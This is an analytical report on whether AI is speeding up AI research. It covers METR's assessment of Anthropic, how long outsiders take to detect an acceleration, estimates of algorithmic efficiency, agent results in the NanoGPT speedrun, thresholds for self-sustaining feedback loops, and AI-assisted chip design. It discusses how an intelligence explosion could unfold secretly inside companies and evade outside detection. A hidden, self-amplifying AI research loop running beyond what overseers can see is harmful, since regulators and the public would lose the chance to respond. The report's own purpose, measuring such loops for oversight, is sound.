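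Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. In the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with α at 2, a model three units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 99.8 per cent, and one four units above scores 99.97 per cent. The extra unit of capability raises the score by only about a fifth of a percentage point, which a few mislabelled answers could hide. A laboratory therefore needs to keep writing harder tests to measure its pace.

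The public evidence therefore supports a speedup much better than it supports a doubling of speed. METR's case for a doubling also rests on material that it saw but could not publish.

### How much of the speed-up is AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

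METR is more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, that Anthropic began to increase its training runs faster than before. It thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments never happened, and that people tried far more of them with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. So far AI mostly helps people with their research. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though staff described "signs of life".

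According to Bot Mutiny, METR also lists ways its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong. The true figure could be higher, for instance if automation is closer than METR believes. It could be lower if causes other than AI contributed more to the acceleration, or if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, since some of the apparent speed-up would then be a return to normal rather than an effect of AI.

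To check whether AI could plausibly be helping this much, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the doubling and in effect runs Greenblatt's two-step conversion in reverse. If training runs keep growing at the old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the total, as Greenblatt estimates, they now have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if they used to supply half, three times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times as fast.

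If labour and computing power matter equally in research and only labour speeds up, labour has to speed up by the square of the improvement in algorithms, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps ten. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that its best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work.

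The match between ten and twelve is less impressive than it looks, because Cotra considers substantially more or less than ten plausible and METR treats the emoji polls as very loose evidence. But the calculation shows that doubling the company's progress requires a very large effect on individual researchers. Anyone who doubts that AI makes Anthropic's staff even four times faster should also doubt that it has doubled the company's progress.

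Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that trains models, but researchers also use computing power for experiments. When AI makes them more productive, a sensible company gives them more of it, because they have more ideas worth testing. Tadepalli borrows the formula that Greenblatt applied to the staff poll, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power 0.45. If AI doubles the researchers' effective labour, research becomes about 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, research becomes twice as fast. Measured in doublings, AI's labour accounts for 55 per cent of that speedup. Applying this proportion to METR's 80 per cent lowers AI's share to 44 per cent.

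This assumes that Anthropic increased its experiments in step with its productivity. The argument is also partly about what "due to AI" means. If the company gave researchers more chips because AI had given them more to test, the change still began with AI. But Tadepalli's distinction is useful for regulation. If experiments need that much extra computing power, limiting it would slow the loop even if nobody could stop the AI from writing code.

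### Thirteen months to an outside finding

METR dates the faster period from October 2025 and published its finding in November 2026, a detection lag of about thirteen months. At double the old rate, Anthropic would have made about twenty-six months' worth of progress in that time.

For the first six months, outsiders could see little. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview (a document on the model's abilities and risks) showed the company's index rising more steeply. How much more steeply depended on the breakpoint, the date chosen to separate the old trend from the new one. A breakpoint just before a strong model makes the new slope look steep, and with only a few models after the break, one score can change the estimated slope a lot.

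Public data that month were mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results it had not been fitted to. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models. These models began to spread in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they do not by themselves explain why Anthropic sped up again a year later.

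In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that dealt with automated research, and judged its evidence inadequate. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from the models was very low, because other evidence had since appeared, but it asked for more leading indicators. By then, the period METR later identified as faster had been under way for seven months.

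METR's team started work at Anthropic another three months later. The investigation took eleven weeks, and publication followed a week after it ended. By late September, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. But until November, outsiders had no judgement from anyone who had seen the internal evidence and did not work for the company.

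Noticing the acceleration took thirteen months, but the lag for the feedback loop itself may be shorter. If other causes produced much of the acceleration in late 2025, AI became the main driver later, on a date nobody has published.

### How soon the numbers could have shown it

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much of the delay was avoidable. Suppose a company's index rises by 15.5 points a year, and on one day the rate increases to 28.8, which is about 1.9 times as fast. Each month the company pulls a further 1.1 points ahead of its old trend. If the measurement error on a model's score is about 3.4 points, the excess becomes larger than the error after

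3.4 ÷ (28.8 − 15.5) ≈ 0.26 years

or roughly three months. A change in October 2025 would have shown up in January 2026.

The time depends heavily on the size of the change. The table holds the old rate and the error fixed and varies the new rate over the range METR considered.

| New rate compared with the old | Extra points per year | Months until the excess passes 3.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.6 | 26 |
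| 1.3 times | 4.7 | 9 |
| 1.4 times | 6.2 | 7 |
| 1.9 times | 13.3 | 3 |
| 3 times | 31 | 1.3 |

So an index detects a dramatic acceleration quickly but a mild one very slowly. A loop that strengthens gradually could run for most of a year before the excess was clear, even with perfect access.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that the old rate is known exactly, that a new model's score is available whenever someone wants one, and that every model falls on the trend line apart from measurement error. If the trend line's prediction is as uncertain as the new score, the combined error is 4.8 points and detection takes more than four months. If Anthropic's normal rate was 20 points a year and the old rate came from a slow period, the new rate is only 1.44 times normal and the excess takes more than four and a half months to detect. New leading models also arrive months apart, so the first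 one after the three-month mark might not appear until month five or six.

A harder problem explains why public models left the question open. Mythos Preview came out about six months after October 2025, so the faster trend would put it about 6.7 points above the old line. A single jump of 6.7 points, followed by a return to the old rate, would give that model the same score. A jump was a reasonable guess because Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new and larger class of model, and a company can move up a size only occasionally.

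The two explanations make different predictions after April. If the acceleration is lasting, later models' lead over the old line should grow by another 1.1 points a month, whereas if there was only a jump, it should stay at 6.7. The predictions take about three more months to differ by more than 3.4 points, so even someone with perfect access could not have told them apart before July.

Someone relying on public models had to wait longer, because the deciding scores came from models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks the public scores could reasonably be read as a one-time jump at Mythos, with no change of pace before or after it, but that the internal models' scores rule this out. Adding the recent internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier system card for a Haiku model.

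METR's analysis could date a model from the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, whether or not the company ever released it. A chart of public releases shows every change late, by three months if the company uses each model only internally for three months before releasing it. If the company starts holding models back for longer, the slope of the public chart also becomes flatter, and a real acceleration can look like steady progress.

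By this estimate, the earliest reasonable date for a confident finding was around July 2026, and METR published about four months later. Better access could have removed most of that delay. The nine months before July are harder to shorten with an index alone, so METR's May request for leading indicators was sensible. Low expectations probably delayed the search too. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

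### Making it routine

The assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or a little over half a year of one person's work. An assessment of that length just fits into a quarter, and assessing five companies every quarter would take about a dozen full-time staff. This estimate leaves out the time of the companies' own employees, and people with the right skills are scarce, but the staff would cost a tiny fraction of what any of these companies spends on research.

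Repeating the assessment would not fix the redactions. METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Several of these are likely to change before a finished model's score does, so the public lost some of the best candidates for an early warning. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That conclusion bears directly on how much time a government has to respond, but outsiders cannot test it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks.

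METR reports that Anthropic said it made the redactions because the confidential details could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, gave the same reason and added that the details were commercially sensitive, though he acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The argument has some force, because a precise account of how AI speeds up research could help others do the same. But the same reasoning will always apply to the best evidence, and the company deciding which details are dangerous also benefits from keeping them secret.

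The concern is about publication, so it does not rule out showing the evidence to a second evaluator or a government under a duty of confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less confrontational approach would be to give two teams the same private data and have them estimate the acceleration separately. If one estimated 1.3 and the other 2.5, the public would learn something important without seeing any training metrics.

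The arrangement depended entirely on Anthropic's consent. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The assessment therefore does not confirm Anthropic's own figure of about 6 per cent for safety work. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also cannot insist on another assessment when the findings are likely to be unfavourable.

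Companies and evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people. According to Bot Mutiny, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. That is reasonable for a single case, but a permanent inspectorate would need firmer rules, such as a waiting period before its staff could join a company they had assessed.

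A similar assessment at another company would have some groundwork to build on, because METR has already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, though not with xAI or any Chinese developer. A new assessment would need dated scores for internal models going back to before AI contributed much, on benchmarks that the company had kept using. OpenAI at least has an internal version of the ECI. A laboratory that had changed its tests every few months, or kept no record of when staff first got each model, might have no usable baseline, and evaluators can't recreate one afterwards unless the old models still run.

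Lighter checks could fill the gaps between full assessments. In one such check, before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked mainly from scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text, which would have to change if the check were meant to warn the public. But the scores are most of what the three-month calculation requires. If a company sent an outside team the scores and the date whenever a new model reached most of its staff, the team could update the trend within days.

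## Algorithmic efficiency: what public data reveal

Outsiders cannot see how much of a company's research is done by AI, but they can try to measure the results. If AI is speeding up the research, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance should fall faster than it used to.

### Reading off a halving time

The simplest way to measure algorithmic efficiency is to choose a level of performance, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through those points. If this year's most efficient model needs a third of the computation last year's needed, efficiency has tripled.

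Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a statistical method that can also compare models of different ability. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the date, the size, the amount of training text and the score at predicting text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to the resources behind it:

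error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each word of text count for more every year, and used a program to find the yearly increase that best fit the data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two improvements multiply. For example, if the value of a parameter and the value of a word each doubled every sixteen months, the computation needed to reach a given error would halve every eight months.

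"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, if a model needs 1,000 units of computation today, developers could match it with 500 units in eight months, 250 in sixteen months and 125 in two years. The requirement falls by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, which people usually round to three.

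The halving time is a poor warning signal for faster research. If the pace of research doubled, the halving time would drop from eight months to four, which is only just outside an interval based on eleven years of models. Anson Ho, one of the lead authors, reports in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that a later calculation with updated data widened the interval to efficiency gains of between 1.5 and 64 times a year. A doubled pace would mean a gain of eight times a year, well within that range.

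### Why newer estimates disagree

Ho's own best guess in that article, from February 2026, is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, which is a halving time of 3.6 months. Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true yearly improvement is between twofold and 50-fold. The estimate includes gains from better data and post-training (the training that follows a model's long first stage) as well as better algorithms.

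Some of the spread comes from thin data. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. If that one comparison set the monthly rate, efficiency would improve 5^12 times, or about 244 million times, in a year. Statistical methods avoid such absurd results but need stronger assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that all developers were equally efficient at any given date, and Parker Whitfill, now at METR, has argued that this could make its estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

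The data are also getting worse. Estimating algorithmic efficiency requires knowing how much computation was used to train each model, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies have disclosed little about this since 2024. Outsiders therefore lost much of their evidence just before AI began to do much of the engineering.

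Even an accurate figure for the efficiency gain would not show where the gain came from. Some of it comes from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of its training computation. Most accounts leave out the computation used to train the larger model, so distillation in this case looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency.

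Gains can also come from scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the historical trend from its parts. They replaced one component at a time in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half of the computation. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 at this small size, while the 2024 trend implies a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

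Most of the missing factor comes from the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as training budgets rise. In the experiments, that advantage was 6.3 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a factor of 3,360 by extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023. The transformer and a better way of dividing a budget between a larger model and more text contributed 88 per cent of that factor, measured in doublings.

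Measured efficiency can therefore rise without any new invention. Suppose a company keeps using the same transformer but increases its training computation 4.1-fold a year, the growth rate Gundlach and colleagues use. Given the slope between those two experimental results, its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows about 1.8-fold a year. If the company then increased computation faster, an outsider's graph would show faster "algorithmic" progress.

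The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, from experiments that stopped at about 10^18 operations to 2023 budgets near 10^23. The experiments also left out post-training. Ho adds that models improved in the year before the article with little growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily than scale.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these problems by holding almost everything constant except the method. Entrants compete to train a small language model, originally 124 million parameters, to a set error on unseen text in the least time. They all use eight NVIDIA H100 processors and the same collection of web text. Every record comes with its code, so anyone can check what changed and when.

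Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and made training 31 times faster, cutting it from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In April 2026, METR (2026) used Claude Code to help classify every record by how original the idea was and where it came from. For instance, upgrading a software library counted as shallow, while a new research idea that others widely adopted counted as a breakthrough.

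Shallow and moderate ideas together made training in the contest about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5, for a total gain of 31-fold. Techniques taken straight from papers and libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations 3.0 and inventions 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Much of the gain therefore came from contestants applying what researchers already knew, so the contest's early pace is a bad baseline for judging whether AI has sped up progress.

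Four records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, are credited jointly to an AI agent and a person. The agents' changes included faster low-level code and a better training schedule. METR rated none of these changes deep, but one agent found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months.

Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since recent human records were much the same. The history also leaves out how much the co-credited people guided the agents, how much computing power the agents used and how many attempts failed. Most reports of AI improving algorithms, including those about Google's AlphaEvolve, omit these details too.

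In July, METR (2026) compared agents and people by cost instead. Interviews with two prolific entrants suggested that each further 1 per cent improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR then started agents built on six models from record 78 and tracked their progress against their total spending, including the cost of experiments. An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than a person only below that budget.

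Agents using GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up in a repeat test. Agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, with horizons ranging from zero to about $3,000. A person would gain about 1.2 per cent for $3,000, so the agents' contribution is small. But GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were less than a year old, so agents had gone from no measurable contribution to a small one in under a year.

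Newer results come from a related contest to reach the target error in as few training steps as possible, where entrants may change only the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text) and a few settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on about 10,000 runs, and that Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, beating a human baseline of 2,990.

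By the time Prime Intellect ran a larger comparison, the human record was 2,600 steps. The models started from 3,290 steps. Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap to the record, Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and Fable 5, the newest, closed 82 per cent. Fable 5 took nearly nine days to reach its best result, while the other two took about three. After 24 hours, the three had closed 16, 36 and 41 per cent of the gap respectively, so much of Fable 5's lead came from the extra time.

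Anyone can run such a test as soon as a model is public, so the detection lag is days or weeks. The main danger is contamination, because an agent that has seen later records, or whose developer trained it on this task, will look better at research than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT.

Methods that work on a small model may also fail on a large one. Leading models have hundreds or thousands of times as many parameters and often use different designs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and disappoint at large scale. Some improvements do carry over. The developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 trained them with Muon, an optimizer that one entrant had invented for the third record. But an idea that helps only at large scale will never win this contest, which is just as serious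 a problem.

### Prices and downloadable models

Outsiders can also track algorithmic efficiency through the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which requires no knowledge of anyone's training run. *The Price of Progress* (2025), also led by Gundlach, follows these prices. To estimate efficiency, it uses the trend for open-weight models, which anyone can download and offer as a service, so competition limits the profit in the price. Dividing the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices gives the fall in computation. For example, if the price drops fourfold in a year and hardware becomes 1.3 times cheaper, each answer takes about a third of the computation it used to.

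The paper's estimate is about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with the 2024 estimate of an eight-month halving time and a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of about fourfold a year. Their similarity offers limited reassurance because one figure is about running models and another is about training them. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which takes more training computation. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits to win customers.

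Outsiders can also measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B reached 145.3 in July 2025. The first closed model to exceed that score, OpenAI's o3, did so fourteen weeks earlier. But the margin of error on the Qwen score runs from 142.0 to 147.8. The lag would be seven months at the bottom of that range and about six weeks at the top.

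Distillation makes the lag between open models and the leader even harder to interpret. If open developers get better at copying, the lag shrinks even though nobody's research has sped up. The leader could also speed up without changing the lag. For example, if open models stay six months behind while the leader's progress rises from 10 index points a year to 20, the gap in ability doubles from 5 points to 10. The gap in points is therefore the better measure for detecting a feedback loop.

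Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that between 2023 and 2025 the computation needed to match an existing level of capability fell by a factor of roughly 16 to 60 per year. Copying may not fully explain this, since Ho notes that some studies find very fast rates even after trying to exclude distilled models.

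The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives the lowest estimate here, using the speedrun's task and holding the data and model size fixed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | NanoGPT, with fixed data and model size | about 1.6 times |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Training without post-training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
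| *The Price of Progress* | Running open-weight models | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, including better data | about 10 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching an existing model, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

### The acceleration of 2024

From April 2024, progress on Epoch AI's index was nearly twice as fast as before, a change about as large as the one METR later found inside Anthropic. That makes 2024 a useful test of whether acceleration reveals a feedback loop. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up in October 2024, by 40 per cent.

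Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures. Reasoning models, together with heavier use of reinforcement learning, are a more likely cause than AI doing the research. AI was doing little of the research at the time. At Anthropic, for example, Claude wrote only a few per cent of the merged code until early 2025. On all three measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

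The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It is based on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The other three concentrate on mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. So a change in training methods, made mostly by people, nearly doubled the measured pace of progress in the fields it suited. An outsider with only the index would have seen the same acceleration that a feedback loop produces.

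The index can also miss an acceleration. The best public score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is about 15 points a year in both periods, even though the second covers most of the time in which METR estimates that Anthropic's internal pace doubled. This is a crude check, because each score could be a few points off.

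### When a loop sustains itself

A feedback loop can speed up research once and then fade, because good ideas get harder to find. The acceleration lasts only if each improvement speeds up research more than the growing difficulty slows it.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Let r stand for returns to research, here the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles once. The next doubling of that total takes twice as much work as the last one, but the AI now works 2^r times as fast. Therefore

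time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1 − r)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, the same time if r is 1, and more time if r is below 1.

Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what those values mean if the first doubling takes a year.

| Returns to research | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
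|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12 months | 18 | 28 | 42 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 3.6 | 12 months | 2 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

In practice, the scenario in the last row would not happen that fast, because training new models takes time. But the rows range from a loop that fades to one that moves faster than any institution can respond. Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that software alone could sustain an acceleration, leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles.

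AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also ask how much a better model helps. In their version, a loop sustains itself if

returns to research × increase in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

One estimate of returns to research divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The relation between training computation and index scores implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. With those values, the feedback loop sustains itself only if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

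Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. If Anthropic's staff became four times as productive over that span, as they estimated in the March poll, the gain per point was about 9 per cent, because 1.09 to the power of 16 is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think four times is probably too high, but that recent points have raised productivity more than earlier ones. They conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

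That conclusion depends on how fast efficiency is improving. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while inputs triple, returns to research are 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls to about 7 per cent, and the loop passes it. But by the first step of Greenblatt's conversion, staff who work four times faster speed up research only 2.15 times, which is 5 per cent a point and below the threshold. The loop could therefore be above or below the threshold on defensible estimates, and the result can depend on the efficiency figure, which outsiders know only to within a factor of 25.

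### A loop that looks like ordinary progress

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a similar condition as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (gain in research productivity × share that survives) ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose an improvement could make research 8 per cent more productive, but only half of that benefit survives testing and reaches the next model, and research has become 5 per cent harder. The reproduction number is then 0.08 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8. Because this is below 1, the effect of the improvement fades from one model to the next. The effect would grow if the number were above 1.

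In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff or chips speed up the whole process without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress does not prove that a loop is self-amplifying. A loop could also pass the threshold of 1 and still look like ordinary progress for a long time. Suppose that without feedback a small gain in capability would lose 63 per cent of its effect within a year, and that improvements take three months to feed back into better research. Under Burtsev's equation, the gain would take almost nine years to double with a reproduction number of 1.1, compared with about one year with a number of 2.

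Studying one company might not be enough either, because companies learn from each other. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and 0.4 from the other's advances, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for growth. An evaluator inside either company could correctly report that its internal loop was fading while the industry's loop was growing.

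### Could a shortage of chips stop the loop?

Many sceptics of a software-only explosion expect the computing power for experiments to run short. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments.

The need for scale would also limit the loop. If the best algorithms work well only in large training runs, better ideas don't help much until a company has more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and training computation. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Doubling efficiency alone leaves capability unchanged, while doubling both raises it to 40,000.

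Ho considers several possible ways around a limit on computing power. Someone might find an algorithm that gives large gains without a larger training run, or enough small improvements might add up. Better data may depend less on scale, so AI could perhaps keep improving models by building better practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Ho doubts that algorithmic breakthroughs are easy to find, since people would probably have found them already, and leans towards thinking computing power will be a strong limit. Ho still sees about a 15 per cent chance that efficiency will improve a hundred-thousandfold in a year once AI research is automated.

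Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the limit directly. They used changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power to estimate how easily one can replace the other in AI research, but their results were inconclusive. A shortage of computing power may be temporary if the fab investment loop supplies more chips, though that loop is slower and leaves more physical evidence.

### The missing measurements

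The data that would help most are inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training computation of recent models, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is divided among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The best test of the computing limit would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that extra researchers alone would barely help, computing power would probably be the constraint.

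Burtsev's number depends on how strongly improvements feed back and how quickly research gets harder. Even with full access, estimating both would take several successive rounds of development. With a new leading model every three months, four rounds would take a year.

Toner and colleagues similarly report from the Georgetown workshop that an extreme intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Participants thought an enormous acceleration could happen secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside them. Early evidence would not settle the matter, because observers would interpret it differently. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one observer may see a basic limit on their intelligence, while another sees poor software tools that someone will soon fix.

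Workshop participants still favoured collecting more evidence. They ranked research tasks in levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to directing a research programme. Almost no tests existed for the top two levels, and signs of progress there might appear only shortly before AI could do everything. Participants suggested timing how long AI takes to move through the lower levels, as a rough guide to when it might reach the top.

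## Chip design: Google's AI-assisted chips

If computing power limits how fast software can improve, better chips raise the limit. Google trains its Gemini models on its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). When Gemini improves a TPU, every part of the chip design loop except manufacturing happens inside Google.

### From specification to data centre

Engineers first specify how much computation a chip must do, how much memory it needs and how much power it may draw. They then write its logic in a language for describing circuits, such as Verilog. In layout, they decide where each part goes on the silicon and how the wires run. They verify throughout that the circuit does what it should, because mistakes are far cheaper to fix before manufacturing. The company then sends the finished design to the fab, a step called tape-out. The first chips come back for testing months later.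 If they work, the fab starts volume production and the company installs the chips in data centres.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts chip design at 18 to 36 months for the most advanced manufacturing processes and 12 to 24 months for older ones. Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026) gives two to three years or more. Both firms have invested in Ricursive, a start-up that promises to shorten design, so they have a reason to stress how slow it is. Google took only 15 months to get its first TPU from design into data centres in 2015, on an older process and without AI.

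Companies rarely publish how long each stage before tape-out takes. The manufacturing times in the table come from the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body. The verification estimate comes from surveys that the Wilson Research Group runs for Siemens, which sells design software.

| Stage | Duration | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Part of the 18 to 36 months | Little |
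| Logic design | Part of the 18 to 36 months | Writes and simplifies circuit code |
| Verification | Around half of project time | Writes and runs tests |
| Layout | Floor plan: months by hand, hours with AI | Places the large blocks |
| Tape-out | A single date | Nothing |
| First silicon | 14 to 20 weeks to make, about 6 to package and test | Little |
| Volume production | The same again for the first batch, about a year to replace the existing stock | Little |
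| Installation | Depends on whether the data centre is ready | Little |

At the slow end, each pass through the factory takes 26 weeks. A company that waits for working samples before ordering in bulk therefore gets its first large batch about a year after tape-out. If design takes 24 months, the whole process takes 36. AI that cut design to six months would halve the total. By Amdahl's law, even instant design would make the process only three times as fast, because manufacturing would still take a year.

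### AlphaChip and its critics

AlphaChip, Google's best-known design tool, works on one part of layout. A chip contains large blocks called macros, mostly memory, and their positions determine how far signals have to travel. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes the method. AlphaChip divides the chip's surface into a grid and places one macro at a time, as if it were playing a board game. Once everything is in place, it receives a score:

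score = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how many wires share the same space, density measures how tightly the parts are packed, and λ and γ set how much each counts toward the score. Over many attempts, AlphaChip learns which placements lead to better scores. Learning is slow because the score comes only at the end and doesn't show which of a hundred placements was bad. The score is also only a proxy for layout quality, because a good layout has to deliver power evenly and meet electrical limits that the formula leaves out.

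*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's method, AlphaChip. The researchers first trained it on older TPU blocks so that it could apply that experience to new ones. In under six hours, it produced floor plans that matched or beat those of human experts on power, performance and area. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Ricursive Intelligence's Founders are Using AI to Shape The Future*, Google has used AlphaChip on four generations of TPU. According to Google's own 2024 account, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, with wires that were on average 3.2, 4.5 and 6.2 per cent shorter, respectively, than those in the human designers' layouts.

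In 2023 a group at the University of California, San Diego, tested the version of the method that Google had released. They compared it with commercial software and with simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, simulated annealing also accepts some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. The older methods often did better.

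In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Anna Goldie, Azalia Mirhoseini and Google's Jeff Dean objected that the San Diego group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon and tested on older kinds of chip. The group answered in a revision of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), which adds tests that start from the pre-trained version Google released in August 2024.

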